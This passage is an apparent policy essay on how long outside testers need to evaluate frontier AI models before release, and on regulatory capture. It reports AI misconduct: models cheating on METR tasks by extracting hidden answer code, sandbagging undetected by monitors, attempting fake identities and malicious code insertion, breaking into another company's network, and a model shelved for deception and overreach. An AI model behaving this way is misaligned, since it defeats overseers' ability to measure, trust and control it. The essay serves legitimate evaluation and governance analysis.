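| Dangerous-capability tests | Automated tasks, recruitment of volunteers | Studies with human participants |
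| Alignment tests | Scenarios, monitoring software | Reading long records of what the model did |
| Safeguard tests | Teams of experts, known attacks | Expert red-teaming, repairs and retesting |
| Analysis and reporting | Statistical code | Human review, the developer's confidentiality check |

Testers' access to a model limits what they can find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets testers examine everything inside the model and retrain it. Testers also need a version without safety filters, because when a model refuses a dangerous question, they can't tell whether it could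 have answered.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tests a model. Its staff connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes the results back. They try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the scaffold that suits it best, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They do this because a badly configured model looks less capable, and so safer, than it is. They then make about 1,000 runs on a larger set of tasks. In theory the runs take a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check any run in which the model may have cheated. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

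Many dangerous-capability tests are automated in this way. In one, the UK AI Security Institute has a model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

Studies with people are slower. To learn whether a model helps novices make something dangerous, researchers can give a random half of their volunteers access to the model and compare how many in each half complete a harmless substitute for the task. If 20% succeed without the model, the study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Researchers can recruit all 160 in advance, but if the laboratory work takes six weeks, more computing power won't shorten it to 30 days.

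Alignment tests check whether a model misbehaves when nobody has asked it to do harm, for example by deceiving its users or exceeding its instructions. Other tests can also reveal such behavior. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Testers would have missed these actions if they had recorded only whether each attack succeeded.

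Safeguard tests need something close to the finished product, so they have to come late. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not verify the fix itself, because it could not properly test the final version before release.

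A review window therefore needs time for repairs as well as tests. Suppose access and setup take four days, testing takes ten, the developer needs six to fix a serious fault, and testers need five to check the fix and three to report. The review then takes 28 days, or 39 if the first fix fails and a second has to be made and checked. Two repairs would fit in a 45-day window, but a 30-day window leaves time for only one.

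Analysis can be the hardest step. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Another month of the same tests would not have settled the question, because METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on.

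### How long outside testers have had

METR says it had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025. The following month, the UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found that testing times ranged from no access before release to more than 20 working days, and wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators still got "days rather than weeks". Less than a week is shorter than METR typically needs for one standard measurement, even if the model has no faults to repair.

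In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with months for earlier ones.

More recent accounts often describe the amount of testing without saying how long testers had. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the model versions OpenAI supplied, but not how many days METR had to test them. Anthropic counted thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which could mean a few people working for months or a hundred working for a week. Developers could clear this up by publishing the date when outside testers first received the final version.

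Longer testing requires developers to assign staff to support it and may force them to postpone a release. But Charnock and colleagues point out that it can reduce false alarms, because evaluators have time to rerun a worrying test and check whether the result was a mistake. Allowing an extra week may help a developer avoid a longer dispute over a danger that doesn't exist.

### Why better models are harder to test

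As models improve, testers need longer tasks to find the limit of what the models can do. METR's main set had 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and in January 2026 METR raised that number to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others take, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Even the larger set was soon close to saturation, where models complete nearly every task and the scores no longer separate them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks were unreliable. Results also became more sensitive to how researchers analysed the data. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those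 of earlier models changed less.

METR has since developed harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and estimate that horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, test sets go out of date quickly. Suppose METR built 30 tasks that each took a person 54 hours, twice the current frontier, and had three people attempt each one. The attempts alone would take 4,860 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. If the trend continued, the best models would reach a 54-hour time horizon in 3.6 months. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so the main constraint is the human work of building and timing the tasks. Most of that work has to happen before the review window opens.

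More capable models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, writes shorter accounts of its reasoning, which leaves monitors less to examine. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum, the model could also deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. Extra days of the same testing would do little to reveal such behaviour. More realistic tests would help, as would records of how the model behaves in real work.

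### How much models improve during a review

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. If the trend continues, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(d/110) over d days:

- In 30 days they grow by about 21%, from 27 hours to 33.
- In 45 days they grow by about 33%, to 36 hours.
- In 90 days they grow by about 77%, to 48 hours.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. A blogger's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while one plausible error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth between 19% and 23% over 30 days, and between 68% and 88% over 90 days.

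A 21% longer time horizon doesn't make a model 21% more dangerous or useful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Skill at software tasks is also little direct evidence of skill at biology or persuasion.

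Still, such rapid growth makes delay more harmful. A model held back for 90 days may lose a good part of its useful life because its rivals can handle much longer tasks by the time it reaches users. Hospitals and banks that need it to find weaknesses in their systems must also wait, while attackers may be using newer models from developers that skipped the review.

The same growth makes rushing more dangerous. The next model may have new abilities that tests and safeguards designed for earlier models could easily miss. A fault can also do more harm in a model that works for days without supervision than in one that can stay on task for only an hour.

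In the review-time model, these two effects can cancel out. The best review length depends on the ratio of the harm from a missed fault to the loss from a day's delay, so if both double, it stays at 69 days in the starting case. Fast progress alone therefore does not justify a shorter or longer review. But if saturated tests also halve the testers' productivity, the best length grows to 97 days, and the chance of clearing a faulty product rises from 1% to 2%. Governments would do better to fund harder tests in advance than to argue over an extra week of review.

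Frequent releases add to the problem. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. With 45-day reviews, testers might have had to start on the second model before or soon after finishing the first.

### Where drugs and aircraft are poor guides

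AI models can change within weeks, whereas a pill taken a year after approval has the same active ingredient as the one in the trials. On 6 August 2026, less than a month after the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding tool, Codex, kept the earlier one. The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls them the August and July versions. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model and its safety tests.) Tests of the July version are only partial evidence about the August one. Aircraft makers also modify approved designs, as Boeing did with the 737, but they need an amended certificate before airlines can fly the modified planes.

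Developers also use models inside the company before release. A drug in a laboratory can't harm patients until someone gives it to them, but an AI agent with access to a company's computers can do damage during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It says it restarted one of those larger runs on 28 August. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models that can block a model before its own staff use it.

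OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in 2025 to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that published weights can't be recalled, Samaa TV reports, but he did not say how long the tests would take. Leaving the release date open until the tests are done makes sense when a release can't be reversed.

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can respond to faults after release more easily than a maker of drugs or aircraft can. OpenAI can change a safeguard for every user at once, whereas American airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months after its grounding. The developer can also see how people use the model and cut off users who misuse it. These powers reduce the harm from a missed fault and so justify a somewhat shorter review before release.

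Staged release also reduces the loss from delay. OpenAI says it continued testing GPT-5.6 during the limited preview. Suppose only testers have the model for the first 30 days of the 69-day review, and a small group of partners also uses it for the other 39. If the partners get a quarter of its total value, the loss from delay falls from 69c to about 59c. The reduction would be larger if the partners were the people who needed the model most, such as network defenders.

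Neither method helps much with a fault that nobody notices, or with harm that is done before the developer can react. A patch can also fail or create a new weakness, so testers need access to the patched version too. The ability to make quick repairs is a poor reason to release a model that might help someone start an epidemic, though it is a good reason to release a chatbot with a few known flaws.

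### When OpenAI stopped its own release

A developer's own review can stop a release even when no law requires it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

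This was OpenAI's second intervention in two months. In August it had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It also expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine whether a company releases a model. OpenAI gave up a planned product, and its staff had deeper access to the model than outside testers usually get. But the company was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost an upgrade rather than its place in the market. The same decision might be harder if a rival were ahead and OpenAI had nothing else to sell. The decision also shows that the review caught one fault, but not how many others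 it has missed.

The fault was also fairly visible. METR made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was easy to see. Because OpenAI had detected and disclosed such behaviour, METR thought the company would probably catch worse tendencies too. But METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. A clean result from OpenAI's next model would be more reassuring if outsiders could check whether the company had fixed the behaviour or only made it harder to detect.

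### Audits between releases

Checking for hidden misbehaviour requires examining a developer's internal systems over a long period, which METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't provide. An auditor who works with a developer throughout the year could examine how the company trains and monitors its models, and follow up on incidents while the records are fresh. When a new model arrived, the auditor would already have accounts, software and some knowledge of the company, and could spend the review period on what had changed.

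In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, instead of testing a single model. METR had unusually deep access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence. METR could at least say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its findings depended on them. Its agreement with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 gave it less freedom, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says its conclusions did not change.

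California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also spreads review over time. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and issue a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries cover the period before release that the federal window mostly leaves out, and the reports on changed models give later versions some scrutiny.

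SB 53 sets no review window that would delay a release, and it requires no outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving government the power to verify it. Singer and colleagues think California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have followed a similar approach, and one Illinois bill that Transformer described in April would add a check on whether companies obey their own safety policies.

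California could make the law more useful for judging review times with little extra effort. Developers already have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. If they also had to disclose the dates of access, the version tested and any tests left unfinished, officials could compare how long testers had with the faults that appeared after release.

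## How speed mandates can lead to regulatory capture

A regulator that has to decide quickly needs help from the firms it reviews, because they run most of the tests and know the product best. Relying on them can save time without doing harm, but it can also lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to steadily shift regulation from the public interest towards its own. Unlike a rushed reviewer, who may miss a hazard the firm would have wanted to know about, a captured reviewer avoids looking for hazards the firm would rather not discuss.

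### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, and that governments run it mainly for the industry's benefit. His article made the idea of "regulatory capture" famous, although he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler thought firms would rather have limits on new rivals than cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share. For example, the board that controlled American air routes had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

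Democracies allow regulatory capture because the gains are concentrated and the losses are spread out. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people a dollar a year and ten firms share the proceeds equally. Each firm gains $30 million a year and can afford lobbyists, while few consumers would spend even an hour fighting the rule.

Stigler also listed delay among the costs that regulation imposes on an industry. He cited a finding that gas sold across state lines, which needed federal review, cost 5–6% more than gas sold within a state because of administrative costs, including delay. A firm therefore has reason to want quick decisions on its own products and slow ones on its rivals'.

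Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. He found that in the early 1930s, states set lower weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were short and trucks competed most with trains. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more. This two-station rule is hard to explain except as protection for the railways. The correlation across states is weaker evidence, since farmers and road quality also affected the limits.

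Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars and journalists find capture too easily. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

- a definition of the public interest that is clear enough for critics to challenge
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

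The shift also has to be consistent or repeated. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the aims that Congress wrote into law as the standard for the public interest.

This test rules out some famous cases. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out rivals. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a re-examination found no sign of improper pressure, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the decision too. Similarly, a speed mandate that Congress passes openly isn't capture just because drug firms or AI developers wanted it. An accusation of capture is stronger when an agency weakens its reviews without instruction from elected politicians.

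Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. In the starting case of the review-time model, releasing a product without review has an expected cost of 300c, where c is the cost of a day's delay, and the best review, of 69 days, costs 99c. If industry pressure cuts the review to 30 days, the cost rises to 140c. That is weak capture, because the public still does much better than with no review. If the review instead keeps its 69 days but officials ignore three-quarters of the serious faults that testers find, the cost reaches about 300c, and the review is no better than none. If they ignore a larger share, the public would be better off without the review, and the capture is strong.

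Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think firms now try to weaken rules and enforcement, which they call corrosive capture, more often than they try to block rivals. Speed mandates mostly risk corrosive capture.

### Money, information, careers and outlook

Fees give an industry influence over a regulator that could lose them. The FDA loses no fees by refusing a single application, but its leaders have to renegotiate the fees every five years, so they have reason to protect their record on review times even if reviews become less careful.

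A regulator with less time to review a product depends more on the firm for information. In the starting case, independent testing finds 90% of serious faults in 69 days but only 63% in 30 days. A regulator that must decide on day 30 will learn about many of the remaining faults only if the firm reports them. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that relying on industry in a complex field can still be best for the public if the alternatives are a ban or no regulation. Reliance becomes capture when the firm uses its advantage to change the decision. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots deceived the FAA about MCAS, which is evidence of intent and action that most accusations of capture lack. A charge of capture also requires a pattern, so it depends as well on the evidence that FAA managers repeatedly sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

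The hope of a future job can influence officials who review the firms they want to work for. A deadline strengthens this influence if it makes an official's reputation depend on moving applications along, because future employers can see that speed but not the careful questions the official asked. People also move from industry into government. For example, when the British government wanted faster decisions from its competition regulator, it chose a former Amazon executive to lead the agency.

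Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook without expecting anything in return. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture, but count it as capture only if firms set out to cause it. Measuring a regulator by its applicants' satisfaction encourages the same outlook. Applicants may be satisfied because they got clear advice and prompt replies, or because the reviewer asked no awkward questions, and the score doesn't show which. Britain's agreed measures for drone approvals include applicants' satisfaction but not accidents.

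Each of these problems is worse because regulators have no comparable measure of missed hazards. A manager can count late decisions every month, but the first safety event for a new drug typically comes years after approval. By then the manager may have been promoted for speed and left.

### Where cancer-drug reviewers went

In a 2016 study in the BMJ, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 doctors who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Twenty-six had left the agency, and 15 of those (58%) later worked or consulted for the drug industry. In a 2018 investigation, the journal Science followed 16 reviewers who had worked on 28 approvals and then left for other jobs. Eleven of them were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated.

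These figures show an opportunity for influence, but neither count shows whether the reviewers who left had been more lenient with firms than those who stayed. Few other employers can use a cancer doctor's knowledge of drug trials, which may explain some of the moves to industry.

Studies of other agencies come closer to measuring the effect, but their results conflict. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other likely employers. The additional patents were of lower quality, judging by citations from later patents. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because winning hard cases showed their skill. The difference may depend on whether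 employers value regulators' expertise or their leniency.

None of these studies tests whether deadlines make the problem worse. They might do so indirectly, if heavy workloads drive reviewers out of government.

In banking, federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that state supervisors' leniency was associated with more bank failures. They linked this leniency to the greater weight state supervisors gave to the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources, but found no evidence that career motives explained it. A growth duty is meant to make regulators give the economy more weight, so it could soften supervision even without pressure from firms. That would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's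 definition, but it could do similar harm.

### What experts say about AI companies

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They asked what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The table lists the channels of influence they mentioned most often.

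| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what outsiders learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Gaining deference through prestige | 7 |
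| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The study counted how many experts raised each channel and did not measure how much each channel changed policy. An effective channel might get few mentions if it is hard to observe. The study therefore provides evidence that companies are trying to influence policy, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss require to show capture, but little evidence about whether policy has moved away from the public interest.

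Short reviews would strengthen information management more than any other channel of regulatory capture. A developer doesn't have to persuade anyone if it supplies a late or incomplete version of its model, because the testers run out of time to examine it.

### The framework that large developers saw first

The American testing framework is the best current case for applying the three-part test. Industry figures certainly acted. Trump postponed signing the order in May 2026 after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, while OpenAI was reportedly in favour, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks had attended official briefings that week, although he was no longer the president's AI adviser. The order Trump signed in June set a 30-day window, down from 90 days in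 the May draft.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then reviewed a draft of the framework and submitted edits in late July, according to Politico coverage cited in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). A White House official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies, but it generally left out smaller and open-source firms, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

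Consulting the three developers was sensible, because a review can fail for practical reasons that only they would spot. But nobody else could respond, whereas federal agencies usually publish a draft rule and invite comments from everyone. Tech Policy Press notes that drug approval and vehicle safety involve published criteria or records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Stan (2026) makes the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A developer that knows the procedure can plan its release date around it, while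 a newcomer can't tell what the reviewers will want or when to approach them.

The advantage is real but smaller than the letter implies. The framework would exempt open-weight models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues reported, so developers of those models don't need to prepare for a review. Small companies with closed models have a stronger complaint. In June, the government had also delayed or suspended models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies that reviewed the draft.

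Secrecy makes the argument hard to settle. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September, and the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the reply of 30 October, in which officials withheld all 60 pages they had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. One of the exemptions they cited covers classified information, although The Next Web had reported in August that the framework was unclassified. Another protects the government's internal discussions, but three companies helped to edit the framework.

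*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators have asked officials about industry influence on the framework. The industry's action is clear from the public evidence, but the rest of the test is incomplete. The window became shorter, but nobody has shown that 90 days would have served the public better, and the companies themselves disagreed. Comparing the drafts from before and after the July edits would show whether the companies corrected technical mistakes or weakened the review. The government could publish that comparison with sensitive passages removed.

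### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, while no outside body with the right expertise checks for errors. IAPS, an AI policy institute, notes that other officials only advise on each designation.

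Unlike the FDA, the NSA doesn't depend on fees from the companies it reviews, so it is less exposed to financial pressure from them. But it uses hacking tools for intelligence work and might want early access to a model it is supposed to judge. A developer that wants to sell to the NSA could also find it hard to dispute the agency's reviews.

The federation proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. The government sponsors these centres and restricts their outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor takes time, and a 30-day window leaves little to spare. The centres could save most of that time by checking the benchmark before a model arrives instead of repeating every test afterwards.

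### Slow reviews can serve the industry too

Removing deadlines would not remove the risk of capture. Established firms can benefit from a slow and expensive review because they can afford to wait, while a new rival may run out of money, so they may face less competition. The economist Sam Peltzman argues that large firms can handle the cost of the FDA's requirements far better than small innovators can (summarised in Conversable Economist, 2022).

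Unequal costs don't prove capture. Carpenter has shown in a theoretical model that large firms can gain an advantage even from an honest regulator that learns from experience. In his data on American drug approvals, though, large firms did not get faster decisions than small ones.

Quick decisions can also reflect what patients want. Activists with AIDS demanded faster approval because they were dying, not because drug firms had captured them. Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA approved drugs sooner when the disease had more press coverage and wealthier patient groups. Matthew McCoy and colleagues (2017) found that at least 83% of 104 large American patient organisations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. But such funding doesn't make their members' wish for treatment any less genuine, and a good definition of the public interest would include that wish.

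The best argument for deadlines is that officials with unlimited discretion can trade approvals for favours. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the administration has used regulatory power to set companies against one another, and that secret rules would let it do the same with AI models. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators asked for the legal authority and public standards behind restrictions on models. A firm that doesn't know when it will get an answer has a strong reason to please the officials who decide. A fixed deadline reduces the officials' power to make the firm wait, provided they must also give reasons.

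### Comparing six designs

The table scores six designs from 0 to 2 on each of five features. A higher score means the firm under review has more opportunity to influence the result. The scores are judgements about the rules and don't measure capture itself. The row for the Warner bill covers Warner's July proposal, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act.

| Design | Who sets the clock | Who pays | Who holds the evidence | What happens on expiry | Whether reasons are public | Total |
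|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-funded drug review | FDA and industry negotiate: 2 | Applicants and taxpayers: 1 | Firm, which must give it to the FDA: 1 | Review continues: 0 | Mostly: 0 | 4 |
| Delegated aircraft certification | Manufacturer plans, FAA decides: 1 | Manufacturer pays its delegates: 2 | Manufacturer: 2 | No expiry: 0 | Partly: 1 | 6 |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Statute: 0 | Taxpayers: 0 | Firm: 2 | Waiver may proceed: 2 | Written reasons, unless the agency is late: 1 | 5 |
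| EU sandboxes | Law: 0 | Mostly taxpayers: 0 | Firm and authority: 1 | No automatic approval: 0 | Partly: 1 | 2 |
| 30-day window | Developer, up to a maximum: 2 | Taxpayers: 0 | Government tests what the developer supplies: 1 | Developer may release: 2 | No: 2 | 7 |
| Warner bill (proposed) | Statute: 0 | Taxpayers: 0 | Government, with the model's weights: 0 | Developer may release: 2 | Partly: 1 | 3 |

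The FDA's time goals score 2 on **clock** because drug firms bargain over them. The 30-day window also scores 2, because the developer chooses both the release date and how many of the 30 days to offer. Delegation scores 1 because aircraft makers plan their own programmes but the FAA can withhold the certificate. Legislators set the time for the other three. Under the Warner bill, the developer still picks the release date but can't offer fewer than 21 days.

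**Payment.** Boeing pays the people who make safety findings about its aircraft, which is the most direct dependence in the table. Drug companies pay fees to the agency whatever it decides, so drug review scores 1. The four AI schemes use public money and score 0, although a regulator with too small a budget may end up relying on the firm's evidence.

**Evidence.** Delegates work inside the manufacturer, and a firm with a waiver under the SANDBOX Act would report on its own risks and benefits, so both designs score 2. Three designs score 1. Drug firms run the trials but must submit the data for the FDA to reanalyse. In an EU sandbox, the authority supervises a test plan agreed with the firm. American testers run their own benchmark in the 30-day window, but only on the version and with the access the developer allows. The Warner bill scores 0 because the NSA would have the weights and could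 run its own tests.

**Expiry.** An FDA review continues after the goal date, and the FAA has no date after which a design becomes legal. An EU sandbox ends with a report, and the firm must still comply with the law before it sells the product. All three score 0, although Europe allows approval by silence for some tests outside sandboxes. The SANDBOX Act scores 2 because silence counts as no objection. The order and the Warner bill also score 2 because developers may release a model even if testers haven't finished.

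**Reasons.** The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, and in 2025 it also began to release its refusal letters. The FAA publishes special conditions and exemptions, but most of its technical findings stay private. The SANDBOX Act requires written reasons but leaves no record when an agency misses its deadline. EU authorities publish yearly reports, but the report on a particular firm becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. The Warner bill puts a board at the federal standards agency in charge of the tests for coverage, which is more open than the order, but the NSA's guidance on each model would go to the developer. These last four each score 1. The order scores 2 because it has a secret threshold and requires no public criteria, as Biometric Update notes.

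The totals weight all five features equally, though they may not be equally important. Doubling the weight of expiry, for instance, raises the SANDBOX Act to 7 and moves it above delegation. The EU's sandboxes don't cover frontier models, so their low total doesn't make them a substitute for reviewing those models. The 30-day window has the highest total, but it gives testers no power to block a release, so a developer has less to gain from capturing them. A developer would have more to gain if Congress made the window binding and kept the rest of the design.

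### Safeguards and how well they work

The best evidence on funding comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The results suggest that a regulator can safely collect fees from an industry if firms can't choose the reviewer or withhold payment. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the source of the money. For the FDA, the equivalent would be a permanent fee, with time goals that Congress or the agency sets after hearing from everyone. No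 country has run a comparable trial on drug review.

If reviewers can stop the clock, they can demand missing evidence and still meet their target. European drug regulators have this power, but nobody has isolated its effect on safety or on capture. The power does more to prevent rushed reviews than biased ones. For example, the FDA extended its review of aducanumab by three months and still approved the drug on evidence that its advisers had rejected. Reviewers should have to publish the reason for each pause, so that they can't use pauses to punish a firm.

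Investigators who are separate from the regulator don't have to defend its earlier approvals. David Graham, the FDA scientist who studied Vioxx, told the Senate in 2004 that the office that had approved a drug was often the biggest obstacle to acting on its dangers. Aviation avoids this conflict because the National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the transport department since 1975. The board criticised the FAA as well as Boeing over the 787 batteries and the door plug. It can't enforce its recommendations, but by its own count recipients have acted on more than 80% of them. That is a good record, though it includes easy recommendations and doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. Investigators also start work only after the harm has happened. For AI they would need a right to see developers' logs, because there may be no wreckage to examine.

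Publishing decisions lets outsiders check both the firm and the regulator. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015), then at the FDA, compared 61 of the agency's confidential refusal letters with what the firms had announced. Eleven firms had issued no press release, and the firms' announcements included only 14% of the statements in the letters. Investors and patients had been relying on accounts that left out most of the problems. The study doesn't show, however, that publishing the letters would improve later reviews.

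AI regulators can keep their most sensitive tests secret and still publish a good deal. Tech Policy Press suggests combining classified tests with a public screen based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. Officials could also publish the general type of fault they found and whether the developer fixed it.

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they can use their contacts for a new employer, but these restrictions are easy to avoid. American law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but they can join a company at once and advise it behind the scenes. Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that salaries bunch just below the level at which such restrictions begin, which suggests that some officials give up pay to avoid them.

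Longer or broader bans could discourage good people from joining a regulator. This would be an especially serious problem for AI, where government testers need skills that developers pay generously for. A better rule might bar reviewers from working for a firm whose model they had recently tested, and let them keep part of their salary while they wait. It should cover the scientists who judge the evidence as well as senior officials, since most of the cancer-drug reviewers whom Bien and Prasad traced were doctors who read trial data rather than heads of the agency.
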